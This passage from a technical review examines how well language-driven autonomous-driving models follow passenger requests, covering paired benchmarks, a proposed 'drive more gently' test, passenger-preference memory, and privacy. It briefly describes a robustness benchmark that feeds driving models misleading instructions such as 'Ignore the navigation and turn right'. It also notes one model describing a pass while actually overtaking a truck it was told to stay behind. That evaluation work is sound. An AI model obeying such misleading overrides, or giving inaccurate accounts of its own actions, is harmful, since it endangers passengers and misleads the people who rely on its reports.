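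The gap between the single-success and paired-success scores is always half the percentage of pairs in which exactly one run succeeded. If a car completes both requests in two pairs out of ten, only one request in four pairs and neither in the other four, it scores 40 for single success and 20 for paired success. The gap of 20 is half of the 40% of pairs in which only one run succeeded.

A car can also complete a pair by luck. If it ignores the passenger and chooses between the two exits with equal probability, it will turn left in the first run and go straight in the second a quarter of the time, so it could score 25. Using the same random seed for both runs should make it choose the same exit twice, but the researchers warn that a seed doesn't always fix every random choice a model makes. A score of 0 doesn't prove that a model ignored the instruction, because it may have responded to the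 instruction but driven badly.

### Mostly one-sided successes

The six main models did poorly in CARLA. They include LMDrive and SimLingo, whose training the previous section described, and Alpamayo 1.5, a 10-billion-parameter VLA from NVIDIA. The last column shows how far, on average, the cars got along the correct path.

| Model | Single success | Paired success | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMDrive | 12.24 | 0.00 | 50.12 |
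| Alpamayo 1.5 | 8.07 | 1.04 | 62.69 |
| SimLingo | 7.81 | 1.04 | 65.04 |
| Qwen-Drive | 1.82 | 0.00 | 43.67 |
| OneVL | 0.52 | 0.00 | 50.69 |
| Impromptu-VLA | 0.26 | 0.00 | 42.02 |

These percentages correspond to 118 successful runs out of 2,304. Only eight of the 118 were in pairs where both runs succeeded. The other 110 (93.2%) had no successful counterpart.

LMDrive behaves most like the always-left car. It completed 14 requests under all three wordings but never completed the opposite request for any of them.

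The strict criteria can hide much of an instruction's effect, as SimLingo's result at one junction shows. The car went straight correctly under all three wordings of that request. When asked to turn left, it met a looser criterion under all three wordings, but two of the runs failed the safety check. The score is therefore one completed pair out of three, even though the car apparently took the requested exit in all six runs. Choosing between the two exits at random would produce that result only once in 64 attempts, so the instruction very probably had an effect there. However, the researchers picked this junction as an example, so it is weak evidence about the other pairs.

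By the looser criteria, SimLingo completed both requests in 35.9% of pairs. That figure isn't good evidence that it followed the requests, because under these criteria the same drive may sometimes pass for both a request and its opposite.

No model completed a pair under all three wordings. SimLingo completed 15 requests under at least one wording but failed nine of them under another. Alpamayo 1.5 completed 16 under at least one wording and failed 12 of them under another. Each wording had only one run, so some of these failures may be due to chance.

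Longer programs were the hardest. The models completed none of the 504 runs that involved visiting places in order, choosing a fallback or returning to a remembered place. All seven successes came from requests to maintain a condition until something happened, which is also the form of "ease off until we are past the school".

A model's description of its driving cannot replace these checks. When told to stay behind a slow truck, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it was completing a pass, and it overtook the truck. In another scene, it described a lane change but correctly stayed in its lane.

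Some of the tasks may be harder than they appear. The main text of *Language2Drive* reports that a driving program with access to the answers completed both requests in every pair. The appendix documents this fully for the reconstructed scenes, with 180 successful runs, but for CARLA it mentions only 47 targeted checks. Models trained on ordinary roads also had to find numbered spaces in an underground car park.

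Poor steering and braking can't fully explain the results, because the researchers found similar results when they examined only the predicted paths. On one set of recorded scenes, the best model scored 38.4 for single success and 1.2 for paired success. In a wider set of pairs from the same source, the two reference paths in each pair were 3.96 metres apart on average, while the models' predictions for opposite instructions differed by only 0.18 to 0.36 metres.

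### Safe driving at the wrong speed

Alpamayo 1.5 drove almost perfectly in the reconstructed real scenes. It scored 97.17 for driving and 100 for safety, meaning it never collided or left the road in 60 runs. But it completed only seven requests and no pairs. Its larger successor, Alpamayo 2 Super, completed eight requests and also no pairs. Eight models each attempted the 30 pairs, and only SimLingo succeeded, completing a single pair.

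The driving score measures progress along the requested path and accepts any position within 5 metres of it. Since a lane is usually about 3.5 metres wide, a car can get full marks while driving in the lane next to the correct one. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 scored 100 both when asked to keep its lane and when asked to move left, although it never changed lanes.

In the pair of runs that SimLingo completed, one request was for 3–7 km/h over the next stretch of road and the other was for 8–12 km/h. The instruction arrived 1.7 seconds into each run, and the car had until the 7-second mark to finish. Every speed measurement on the marked stretch had to lie within the requested band. The bands don't overlap, so a car that drove at the same steady speed both times would fail at least one run. SimLingo passed both, with driving scores of 97.82 and 85.78, while Alpamayo 1.5 passed neither.

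Some other speed pairs are much less reasonable tests of a passenger's control. In one, the bands are 19.25–20.75 and 21.25–22.75 km/h, a difference that few passengers would notice. In another, the marked stretch is only 1.5 metres long. Because 21 of the 30 pairs concern speed, imprecise speed control probably accounts for some of the failures.

Even so, the requests hardly changed how Alpamayo 1.5 drove. Its speeds under opposite speed requests typically differed by 0.21 km/h, compared with 3.51 km/h for SimLingo.

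### Asking for a different turn

Martinez-Sanchez and Greer tested Alpamayo on real recordings of the 321 junction crossings where a computer had chosen the turn at random. They stopped each recording shortly before the stop line, asked the model to make each of the other permitted turns, and checked whether its predicted path made the requested turn. They also ran the model without an instruction, and the gain in the table is the improvement over that run in percentage points.

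| Model | Correct at 15 m | Gain | Correct at 5 m | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 31% | +2 | 27% | +2 |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | 32% | +8 | 10% | +2 |
| Alpamayo 2 Super, further trained | 55% | +31 | 25% | +18 |
| Qwen-Drive, sentence only | 43% | +19 | 34% | +21 |
| Qwen-Drive, sentence and command code | 78% | +54 | 89% | +77 |

At 15 metres, the instruction barely increased how often Alpamayo 1.5's predictions matched the requested turn. They matched almost a third of the time with the instruction and 29% of the time without it. Without the gain column, the first figure could be mistaken for how often the model follows instructions.

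On a separate set of drives with a passenger, Alpamayo 2 Super correctly predicted about nine in ten of the turns the driver made. Removing the passenger's instruction changed its average error by 1 centimetre, so the model could evidently predict the turns from the camera images and the car's recent motion.

Further training on drives guided by Google Maps made Alpamayo 2 Super much more responsive, but the effect faded as the car approached the junction. At the stop line, it predicted only 4% of the requested alternative turns, a gain of 3 points. The gain rose to 15 points when the researchers changed the input so that the car appeared to be parked. The car's recent history seems to weaken the instruction's effect, although the change affected both the images and the recorded motion. The same could happen with a request to drive more gently, because the recent motion shows the old driving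 style. Alpamayo 2 Super also received black images for its six missing cameras, so it might do better with its usual cameras.

Qwen-Drive followed command codes, such as the one for "left", far more reliably than sentences. This helps with navigation, but a passenger who wants a gentler ride must ask for it in a sentence unless engineers add a code for it.

### The missing test of "gently"

None of the pairs that *Language2Drive* describes contrasts soft with hard acceleration, or low with high jerk. The task list covers junctions, lanes, speeds, overtaking, parking, named places and sequences of events. Four of the CARLA pairs concern the car's relation to another vehicle. The paper doesn't give their wording, but the scoring program can check headway, so some of them may test following distance. A separate safety test includes a request to follow another car by less than a second, which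 the model is supposed to refuse.

Acceleration and jerk do appear in a measure of driving quality, which the researchers calculated on 24 routes without passenger requests. This measure uses the same loose limits as SimLingo's comfort score, and a car that barely moves scores very well on it. Qwen-Drive scored 0.996 out of 1 on this measure and 0.006 for efficient progress.

The benchmark therefore doesn't show whether any of these models can drive more gently on request. It does give reason to doubt that they can, since they seldom carried out much more explicit requests. But "more gently" may be easier to meet than a 1.5 km/h speed band, because any noticeable softening would at least partly satisfy the request.

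Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing whether the instruction changes the driving in *Cartender*. To train a model on several possible drives through each recorded scene, they had a vision-language model propose alternatives and matching instructions, and a program turned these into paths. The finished system completed both requests in 57.0% of 200 manoeuvre pairs, compared with 23.7% for a version trained only on the recorded drives.

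They also tested 64 pairs with requests for gradual or strong acceleration or braking. Their system's predicted speeds differed in the right direction in 64.6% of pairs, and by more than 0.2 m/s in 53.1%. For a comparison system, which the paper doesn't identify at that point, the figures were 43.8% and 12.5%.

This is evidence that a model can learn to respond to the manner of driving as well as the manoeuvre. But the test measured speed, and its threshold of 0.2 m/s is low. If that difference builds up evenly over the five-second prediction, the accelerations differ by only 0.04 m/s², which is too little for a passenger to feel. The tests were also open-loop.

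Chen and colleagues tested SimLingo too, and it completed both requests in 50% of pairs, compared with 1% in *Language2Drive*. The two tests used different tasks and criteria, so a paired score is informative only if the criteria are reported with it.

In closed-loop tests, Srewa and colleagues named a driving style in SimLingo's prompt. SimLingo's average speed rose by only 6.2% between "conservative" and "aggressive", and its acceleration followed no clear order. Their own system looks up examples of people driving in the requested style. Between the same two styles, its speed rose by 19.8% and its acceleration by 24.9%, while its comfort score fell by 15.7%. The requested style clearly changed the driving, but these figures are averages over whole routes, and a faster car tends to accelerate more anyway. A finer test is needed to show whether a passenger can get softer braking at the same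 speed.

Wang and colleagues measured speed, acceleration and headway with and without driving-style instructions. Their car accelerated less under conservative instructions and followed more closely under aggressive ones. They attribute the difference in following distance largely to a time-to-collision threshold that they adapted to each style.

### Benchmarks that vary the route, the skill or the wording

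Earlier benchmarks also combine language with closed-loop driving, but they don't score opposite requests in pairs. In LangAuto, which Shao and colleagues published with LMDrive in 2023, the instructions change with the route. The routes run through eight simulated towns in 21 combinations of weather and daylight. About 5% of the instructions are deliberately misleading and last for one or two seconds. The main score is CARLA's usual one, based on route completion and infractions.

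LangAuto tests whether a model can navigate using language instructions, but not whether language affects its driving style. A rough ride and a smooth one along the same route get the same score if neither breaks a rule.

*Drive4C* (Sohn, Dillitzer and colleagues, 2025) uses questions about traffic scenes and instructed driving tasks to test semantic, spatial, temporal and physical understanding separately. Current models did well at semantic understanding and at anticipating what would happen, but struggled with spatial, temporal and physical understanding. The separate results are useful for requests about comfort, because a model with good semantic understanding may recognize that a dizzy passenger wants a smooth ride but misjudge how early the car must brake to provide one.

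Hamid, Cui and Liang (2026), in *ICR-Drive*, keep the LangAuto route, traffic, weather and random seed fixed and rewrite the instructions. They made eight versions of each of four kinds. "Proceed ahead and make a left turn" might become "Just up ahead, take a left" (paraphrased), "Make a turn up ahead" (vague), "turm left at the junciton" (misspelt) or "Ignore the navigation and turn right" (misleading). These are the driving scores of LMDrive and a similar model, BEVDriver:

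| Instruction | LMDrive, shortest routes | BEVDriver, shortest routes | LMDrive, full test | BEVDriver, full test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.4 | 70.2 | 35.6 | 48.9 |
| Paraphrased | 55.5 | 61.2 | 40.8 | 43.3 |
| Vague | 55.2 | 60.4 | 28.5 | 31.3 |
| Misspelt or oddly typed | 56.0 | 69.7 | 45.1 | 42.8 |
| Misleading | 36.8 | 37.7 | 31.2 | 34.7 |

The wording clearly affected the driving. On the shortest routes, rewording an instruction without changing its meaning lowered LMDrive's score by 15 points. A vague instruction such as "make a turn" is different, because no driver could know which way to turn.

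Oddly, misspelt instructions raised LMDrive's score on the full test by 9.4 points when a fixed set of rules produced the mistakes, but lowered it by 5.0 points when GPT-4o wrote them. Hamid and colleagues report no measure of spread, so it is hard to tell how much of either change is due to chance.

A model can evidently react to the wording of a request without reliably following its meaning. To detect both problems, a test needs paraphrases, which should leave the driving unchanged, and opposite requests, which should change it.

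### A paired test for "more gently"

A test of "more gently" against "more briskly" could use the same paired design with different criteria. Suitable scenes allow either style of driving, which dense traffic often prevents. Examples include pulling away on an empty street, stopping for a red light 250 metres ahead, taking an open bend, and following a vehicle that slows down. Before testing a model, the researchers should check that a scripted driver can complete each scene in both styles.

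Events in the test should depend on the car's position instead of the clock. If a light turns red after 20 seconds, the car told to drive briskly may already have passed it, leaving no braking to compare. The light should turn red when the car is 250 metres away.

Each scene needs five runs from the same starting state:

- "Please drive more gently."
- "Please drive more briskly."
- No request, which gives the baseline for "more".
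- "Please drive more slowly," to find out whether the model treats gentle and slow as the same thing.
- An irrelevant remark, such as "The weather is lovely today," to find out whether any sentence at all changes the driving.

The gentle run passes if it meets the earlier criterion for "gently" and its peak acceleration in the direction the scene tests is at least a quarter lower than in the run with no request. The brisk run passes if that peak is at least a quarter higher than in the run with no request and the car finishes sooner than it did in that run. The brisk car must also obey the speed limit, brake at no more than 3 m/s² and keep a headway of at least 1.5 seconds.

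The invented figures below show how four cars would do when pulling away on a street with a limit of 14 m/s:

| Car | Peak after "more gently" (m/s²) | Peak with no request (m/s²) | Peak after "more briskly" (m/s²) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the words | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | Fails both |
| Treats "gently" as "slowly" | 1.2, but stops accelerating at 10 m/s | 1.2 | 1.2 | Fails both |
| Softens after any remark | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 | Passes "gently" only |
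| Follows both requests | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | Passes both |

This test compares a car's driving with its own to see whether the instruction changes it, so a car that always drives gently gets no credit. In the left-or-straight test, a car that also ignored the instruction scored 50 for single success.

The test measures the car's motion, so it works equally well for planner settings, generated programs and VLAs. It should include several direct wordings of each request. Hints such as "I'm feeling dizzy" need a separate score because people may disagree about the right response.

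Repeated runs with the same request would show how much the driving varies on its own. Researchers can also count reversed pairs, in which the car drove more briskly after "gently" than after "briskly". If the request doesn't affect the driving, correct and reversed pairs are equally likely. If 40 scenes produce 12 correct pairs, two reversed pairs and 26 with no clear difference, the probability that at least 12 of the 14 clear pairs would be correct by chance is less than 1 in 100.

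Finally, people should ride in both versions of the drive without knowing which request the car received, and say which was gentler. This requires a real car or a moving simulator. If they can't reliably pick out the gentle ride, the criterion needs changing, even if the car consistently meets it.

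## Remembering how a passenger likes to be driven

A passenger who gets carsick doesn't want to ask for a gentle ride on every trip. A car that remembers the request can drive gently from the start, but if the passenger meant only one badly paved street, the car will drive more gently than necessary for weeks.

### Requests, preferences and habits

A temporary request applies to the current stretch of road or trip, such as "Ease off, I'm pouring coffee". A standing preference is a lasting wish the passenger has expressed, such as "I always want plenty of room in front". A habit is a pattern the system infers from behaviour, such as how the person drives or when they take over from the car.

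"You brake too hard" may refer to the last junction or to every trip so far, and the wording often doesn't settle which. Passengers' own driving habits are the least certain guide to their preferences, because behaviour has many causes. Nine of the 15 people in Basu and colleagues' simulator study preferred a style other than their own in at least one of four driving tasks, and the difference between the two styles varied with the task. In *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), another simulator study, only some participants preferred a style like their own, and most favoured a passive one that adapted to traffic. A system that copies someone's driving may therefore get their preference wrong even if it records their habits correctly.

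Preferences also go out of date. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, points out that people's habits change and software updates can change what the car can do, so an old profile may mislead both the car and the person. Feng also distinguishes preference from readiness, because in a car that may hand control back to a human, a record that someone likes brisk driving doesn't show that they are paying attention and able to take the wheel.

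### Three forms of memory

| Form | What it holds | How it affects the driving | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running conversation | What the passenger has said on this trip | The language model reads it in the prompt | It ends with the trip |
| Stored records | Past requests, the settings they produced, and feedback | The model reads all of them, or the most similar ones | A record may not fit the present trip |
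| Numerical profile | Numbers learned from driving, ratings or questionnaires | A planner or neural network uses them directly | A passenger can't easily correct it in words |

The running conversation suits requests that apply to the current trip, such as the follow-up changes that Martinez-Baselga and colleagues' system accepts during a drive. Stored records carry over to later trips, and people can read and correct them because they are text.

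A numerical profile can be as simple as three weights. In a simulation without language, Mo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving*, learned how much a passenger cares about speed, soft acceleration and motion sickness. The system compares pairs of trips and assumes that the passenger preferred the one with the higher average emotion score, which a real car would have to get from a monitoring system. It then looks for weights that explain these choices. The assumed probability that a passenger prefers trip A to trip B is

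exp(−cost of A) ÷ (exp(−cost of A) + exp(−cost of B))

where each cost is the weighted sum of the trip's slowness, acceleration and sickness. If A's cost is lower by 1, the probability is 73%.

The learned weights raised the average emotion score in seven of nine tests, which combined three invented passengers with three levels of susceptibility to motion sickness. The weight on collision risk stays fixed, but a heavier weight on acceleration can still reduce its relative influence, as it did for the dizzy passenger. Mo and colleagues assume that a passenger's preference doesn't change while the system is learning it.

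### Talk2Drive in the field

Talk2Drive, the system on the Lexus described at the start, stores records. In *Personalized Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2023) describe testing it in what they call the first field experiment of its kind to cover several driving scenarios.

The passenger says the keyword "command" and then the request, which Whisper and GPT-4 turn into new speed and steering settings. GPT-4's prompt describes the situation using weather, speed limit and traffic data from online services. The car ignores GPT-4's settings if they are in the wrong format or have unsuitable values, such as a target speed above the limit.

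After the trip, the passenger says "evaluate" and comments on the driving. The system saves the request, GPT-4's command and the feedback as text in that person's profile. On later trips, it adds this history to the prompt, with an instruction to learn what the driver wants. If someone has reacted differently to similar commands, GPT-4 gives priority to the latest reaction.

The seven drivers, whose average age was 27, tested highway and intersection manoeuvres at a proving ground in Indiana and slower driving in a stadium car park. Someone always sat in the driver's seat, ready to take over. The drivers did not know whether they were riding with Talk2Drive or a simple program that reacted to keywords such as "accelerate". Speech recognition added about 0.3 seconds to GPT-4's delay of up to 1.8 seconds.

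The takeover rate is the number of trials in which the driver took control, divided by all trials. The first figure in each cell is for the keyword program and the second for Talk2Drive:

| Scenario | Direct requests | Strong hints | Mild hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.33 → 0.07 | 0.63 → 0.20 | 0.77 → 0.31 |
| Intersection | 0.33 → 0.11 | 0.71 → 0.29 | 0.48 → 0.21 |
| Car park | 0.07 → 0 | 0.20 → 0 | 0.67 → 0.24 |

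Talk2Drive had 56 to 100% fewer takeovers than a keyword program in every condition tested. This is good evidence that drivers were happier with a system that understood them, but the keyword program was a weak baseline because it could do little with remarks such as "I feel a bit motion-sick right now". The comparison doesn't show whether memory helped.

For that, Cui and colleagues ran a separate test in the car park with three drivers:

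| Driver | Takeover rate without memory | With memory | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.14 | 0.07 | 50.0% |
| B | 0.23 | 0.08 | 65.2% |
| C | 0.29 | 0.18 | 37.9% |

The paper's claim that memory reduces takeovers "by up to 65.2%" is the result for driver B alone. The number of trials is probably also small. If each driver made equally many trips with and without memory, the smallest numbers that fit the reported results are 14, 13 and 17 trips per condition, with takeovers falling from 2 to 1, from 3 to 1 and from 5 to 3. A total drop from ten takeovers to five, with 44 trips per condition, could easily be chance. Takeovers fell for all three drivers, which is encouraging, but drivers may also become more tolerant as they get used to the car, and the paper doesn't give the order of the trips.

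### A smaller model on board

The same group later replaced GPT-4 with a model that runs in the car without an internet connection. *On-Board Vision-Language Models for Personalized Autonomous Vehicle Motion Control* describes the model, which has 9 billion parameters and receives a camera image as well as the request. It responds in 1.6 seconds on average.

The model outputs six numbers. Three are weights for the steering controller, and the other three set how the speed controller calculates acceleration from the current speed error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. If the first of these three numbers, which multiplies the current speed error, is 0.5 and the car is 2 m/s below its target speed, that term contributes 1 m/s². Lowering the number to 0.3 reduces the contribution to 0.6 m/s², so the system can soften the acceleration without lowering the target speed.

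Each user has a separate memory. Each record in it contains the request, a description of the scene, the six numbers and the user's feedback. For each new request, the system uses retrieval, as Bi and colleagues did, but searches that user's own history instead of general examples.

Seven people tested the car on acceleration, lane changes and left turns, again without knowing which system was driving:

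| Request | Default controller | On-board model |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 19.4% | 5.6% |
| Moderately direct | 12.1% | 6.1% |
| Indirect | 36.1% | 8.3% |

These takeover rates are consistent with 105 pairs of trips, the number seven people would produce by giving five requests in each of three manoeuvres. The driver took over on 24 trips with the default controller and on seven with the model. The difference is clear, but the default controller did not respond to requests at all.

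Three people then tested the memory. They took over on 44.4% of trips with the default controller, 24.4% with the model alone and 6.7% with the model and its memory. These rates are consistent with 20, 11 and 3 takeovers in 45 trips each. This is stronger evidence for memory than Talk2Drive's result, but it still comes from only three people.

Neither the takeover rates nor the ride measurements show whether gentle requests produced gentler rides. The paper averages acceleration and jerk over ten different commands. Mean jerk along the road was slightly lower than with the default controller in the acceleration runs (3.07 against 3.27 m/s³) and slightly higher in the lane changes (3.35 against 3.14 m/s³). In a separate comparison, the six numbers mostly fell within the ranges that experts considered right for the request, scoring 90 to 96 out of 100.

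### What a takeover measures

A takeover shows that someone disliked the driving enough to intervene. This is stronger evidence than a polite answer on a questionnaire, and it can be used without defining "gently". But it doesn't show whether the problem was speed, braking or the gap ahead, or how far the car was from what the person wanted, so both systems also store spoken feedback.

People also differ in how readily they intervene. The three who tested the on-board memory took over from the default controller on 44% of trips, compared with 23% for the seven people in the main test. A driver who doesn't take over may be satisfied, patient or not paying attention. Feng notes, in discussing trust, that people can willingly let a car drive even when they are unable to resume control.

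A low takeover rate also doesn't mean that the driving was safe, because someone who has asked the car to hurry may accept a small gap without touching the brake. When Talk2Drive did not yield at the intersection, its average time to collision was 0.94 seconds, below the 1.5-second threshold that Cui and colleagues had set. (They describe these values as above the threshold.) The drivers in their human baseline came almost as close, at 1.14 seconds.

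A passenger in the back seat can't take over at all, so a robotaxi would need some other sign of dissatisfaction.

### Drive My Way: a profile learned from driving

Wang and colleagues built Drive My Way by adding a numerical profile to SimLingo, the VLA described earlier. Their 30 drivers answered questionnaires about their personal background, driving history and usual reasons for driving. One network turns these answers into an embedding, and a second network creates another from a short driving recording, which includes the camera images, the car's motion and how the driver used the pedals and steering wheel.

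Training brings the two embeddings of the same driver closer together and moves those of different drivers apart. For each stretch of driving, the error is

−log(exp(*s*own ÷ τ) ÷ sum of exp(*s*j ÷ τ) over all drivers *j*)

where *s*j is the similarity between this driving and driver *j*'s questionnaire, *s*own is the value for the person who was driving, and τ sets how strongly differences in similarity count. Suppose there are three drivers, τ is 0.2, and the similarities are 0.8 for the right driver and 0.4 and 0.2 for the others. The error is then 0.17. If the right driver's similarity drops to 0.4, the error rises to 0.86.

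Once the networks are trained, the system can create a profile for a new driver from the questionnaire alone, without any recorded driving. The profile is a guess based on people who gave similar answers, so two commuters with identical answers get the same profile even if they drive very differently.

The profile enters the VLA along with the camera image, the route and any instruction. An added part of the network makes small corrections to SimLingo's speed and steering. In further training, the model generates four responses to each situation, and a program rewards those closest to what the driver did. The model also trains with the profile of the most dissimilar driver, using a rescaled version of the recorded action as its target. The printed scaling formula seems to be inverted, because it would exaggerate a brisk driver's acceleration when the model is given the gentle driver's profile.

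For instructions, Wang and colleagues used a different reward:

reward = *w*s × safety + *w*e × efficiency + *w*c × comfort

For each instruction and scene, GPT-5 proposed the three weights, a preferred speed, a minimum time to collision and limits on steering and acceleration, which experts then reviewed. Safety is 1 if the time to collision meets the minimum and 0 otherwise. Comfort is also 1 or 0, so driving more softly than the limits require doesn't raise the score. Efficiency falls as the car's speed moves away from the preferred speed.

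### How the car drove

The closed-loop test used Bench2Drive, a set of CARLA routes, and each run ended at its first collision. SimLingo received the same instructions. "Success" is the share of routes the car completed successfully, and a higher comfort score is better.

| System and instruction | Speed (m/s) | Mean acceleration (m/s²) | Gap ahead (m) | Comfort score | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
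| Drive My Way, aggressive | 7.72 | 6.01 | 26.4 | 21.6 | 67.4% |
| Drive My Way, neutral | 6.34 | 5.43 | 27.6 | 28.7 | 71.0% |
| Drive My Way, conservative | 6.18 | 5.26 | 30.1 | 34.6 | 71.6% |
| SimLingo, aggressive | 7.66 | 5.39 | 26.0 | 18.6 | 65.8% |
| SimLingo, conservative | 7.21 | 5.29 | 29.1 | 27.0 | 65.6% |

Drive My Way's speed is 25% higher with the aggressive instruction than with the conservative one, compared with 6% for SimLingo. When Wang and colleagues kept the three reward weights fixed during training, the speed difference almost disappeared.

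Most of the difference lies between aggressive and neutral. The conservative instruction lowered mean acceleration by only 3% from neutral, to 5.26 m/s², more than twice the level that people in the comfort experiments called terrible. The figure may be an average of peaks instead of a true mean, but even then the ride would hardly be gentle.

An instruction changes the driving relative to the passenger's profile. In emergency-braking scenes without an instruction, the car averaged 8.06 m/s with driver 1's profile and 4.61 m/s with driver 2's. An aggressive instruction raised these speeds to 9.58 and 4.97 m/s. Using the person's usual ride as the baseline is a sensible way to interpret "more briskly", but driver 2 might be annoyed that the car is still far slower than driver 1's ordinary ride, even with the aggressive instruction. The instruction also made driver 1's car less safe, lowering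 its driving score from 95.1 to 84.0.

### Did people recognise the driver?

Wang and colleagues report that the car drives recognisably in each driver's own style. In the first of two tests, they sorted the drivers into clusters by their recorded driving, gave the car a driver's profile, and checked whether its driving fell into that driver's cluster. It did in 92% of runs for each of two drivers from the training data and 83% for each of two new drivers. A comparison system that used a simple preference for speed or comfort matched the driver's cluster in 25 to 58% of runs.

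These figures probably come from 12 runs per driver. They are well above the comparison system's, but the paper doesn't give the number of clusters. If there were only two, guessing would be right half the time. Matching the car's driving to the right cluster also shows only that it drives like a group of similar people.

In the second test, ten people compared each driver's recordings with the car's driving and rated their similarity from 1 to 10. Average ratings for the same four drivers were 7.8 to 8.7, compared with 3.5 to 6.2 for the comparison system. These ratings suggest that the car's driving resembled each driver's, but the evaluators did not have to pick the right driver from several. A better test of recognition would show them one driver's recording and four versions of the car's driving, each with a different profile, and ask which version uses that driver's profile.

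Drive My Way may have learned people's driving habits well, but neither test shows that they would want to ride in a car that drives the way they do. Basu and colleagues' participants preferred a more defensive style than their own.

### When the memory doesn't fit the trip

None of these experiments tested memory on difficult cases, such as someone changing their mind or a preference that depends on the weather. *VehicleMemBench* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested such cases for cabin settings such as seats, lights and air conditioning. Language models wrote long histories for 50 groups of three people who share a car. An assistant then received 500 requests that it could carry out properly only by remembering the right preference, and a program checked whether every setting ended up correct.

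The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, got 90.6% right when the researchers supplied the relevant memory, 64.8% when it relied on its own running summary of the history, and 19.4% without any memory. These are the results by type of case:

| Case | Gemini 3 Pro, memory supplied | Gemini 3 Pro, own summary | Qwen3-Max, memory supplied | Qwen3-Max, own summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users with different preferences | 92.6% | 67.8% | 90.6% | 67.8% |
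| Preference that depends on a condition | 87.3% | 62.8% | 77.5% | 52.0% |
| Preference that has changed | 90.0% | 62.2% | 84.4% | 57.8% |
| Corrected mistake | 88.7% | 69.4% | 71.0% | 67.7% |

Newer models may do better, but the gap between memory supplied to the model and memory it made itself was large for every model tested. The summaries preserved the general preference more reliably than the exact value. A car with the same weakness might record that a passenger likes soft braking but not how soft it should be.

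A passenger who says "keep more distance" in a downpour may not want a long gap on a dry day. Talk2Drive's records contain the request, the command and the feedback, but not the weather, so the preference can't be linked to rain unless the passenger mentioned it. The on-board system stores a description of the scene but searches only by the wording of the request, so on a wet day it might retrieve three dry-weather records and miss the relevant one from a rainy drive.

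The on-board model detects the weather from the camera image. It chose more cautious settings in bad weather than in sunshine in 61 to 72% of cases, depending on the manoeuvre, compared with 71 to 89% for GPT-4o. This caution is general, though. To remember what a particular passenger wanted in rain, the system would have to store the weather condition with the preference and check it each time before applying the preference.

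Chen and colleagues found that disagreements between two passengers were the easier kind of case, but in their test one person's preference was always the correct one to apply, and the assistant only had to work out whose. Everyone in the car feels the same braking, so it can't be set separately for each person as seats can.

Separate profiles, as in Talk2Drive, don't settle how the car should drive when passengers with different preferences ride together. Averaging their preferences can fail too. If one passenger wants sideways acceleration of at most 1.0 m/s² and another accepts 3.0, the average of 2.0 would still feel bad to the first. With an optimising planner, the car could use the stricter limit for each quantity. This works when one passenger is carsick and the other wants a longer headway, but not when one is carsick and the other is late. In that case, the passengers have to decide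 between themselves, and the system should ask them instead of choosing the car owner's profile.

Talk2Drive could mistake a comment about an emergency for a lasting preference. In its sample record, the passenger's comment was that an urgent-care trip went "a little bit too fast". It is hard to tell whether that applies to medical trips, to every hurried trip or to driving in general.

Giving priority to the latest feedback makes such mistakes more likely. Suppose a passenger has wanted braking of at most 1.0 m/s² on 19 trips and accepts 3.0 on the twentieth because of an emergency. A system that follows the latest trip will brake at up to 3.0 next time, while one that averages all 20 will limit braking to 1.1. But if the passenger's preference has changed to 2.0, the averaging system will have raised its limit only to 1.05 after the first such trip. One number isn't enough to distinguish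 a lasting change from an exception. The car could ask "Should I drive like this from now on?" and let the new setting expire if it gets no answer.

In *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), riders described changing the volume and temperature by voice, and the researchers found that riders could also choose the colour of the roof light in the app. The driving was standardised, which participants considered an advantage over human drivers. A robotaxi that drives differently for each passenger would be somewhat less predictable.

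Talk2Drive stores its records on the car's computer. In a robotaxi fleet, a passenger's next car wouldn't have those records, and the first car would keep storing the history of someone who may never ride in it again. The records would have to move with the passenger's account, and each car would have to switch records reliably between trips. Drive My Way's approach also suits robotaxis poorly, because some passengers don't drive and have no driving habits to learn.

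### What the system stores and who can see it

According to the project page by Cui and colleagues, the memory in the vehicle stores all data from interactions between the passenger and the car. But the language model runs on remote servers and its prompt includes this history, so the records leave the car each time the passenger makes a request, even though the permanent copy stays on board. An entry such as "I'm on my way to the urgent care" reveals something about the passenger's health as well as their driving preferences.

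The on-board system runs both the speech recogniser and the language model in the car, so it doesn't need to send this data away. This doesn't protect the data from other people who use the car or from whoever services it. The papers on the two systems do not discuss who may read the records, how long the car keeps them or how a passenger can delete them.

Numerical profiles can require even more personal data. Drive My Way needs a questionnaire about a person's background, and Mo and colleagues' method would need to continuously monitor the passenger's emotions and whether they are looking outside, looking inside or closing their eyes. Passengers also can't find and correct mistakes in a list of learned numbers the way they can in a text record.

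Feng recommends making changes to the memory and the software traceable, so that engineers can identify which change made things worse. Feng also proposes long-term tests that compare lasting memory with recent history alone and with no memory. For driving style, these tests should include a wet week, a second passenger and one real emergency, and should check whether the remembered preference still produces the ride the passenger wants.

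## Detecting misread, ambiguous and unsafe requests

A car that stores a misread request will repeat the mistake on every trip, so it needs to catch misreadings early. But a passenger who asks for a gentle ride and gets a rough one can't tell whether the car misread the request or something went wrong later.

### Four failures behind one rough ride

| Failure | Example after "Drive more gently" | What can catch it |
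|---|---|---|
| The car mishears the words | The speech recogniser writes "Drive more urgently" | Repeating the request back |
| It chooses the wrong meaning | It lowers its speed but brakes as hard as before | Describing the planned change, or asking a question |
| It has the right meaning but the wrong strength | Peak braking falls only from 3.0 to 2.9 m/s² | Naming amounts, comparing plans, or listening to complaints |
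| It changes the right setting, but the ride stays the same | The weight on acceleration rises, but peak braking stays at 3.0 m/s² | Measuring the car's motion |

Speech recognisers mishear commands often enough to matter. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) tested the published software of Talk2Drive, the system on the Lexus, by speaking 30 commands into a laptop for each of four language models. Whisper transcribed the commands every time, but the average word error rate (the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken) still varied between 9% and 17% across runs.

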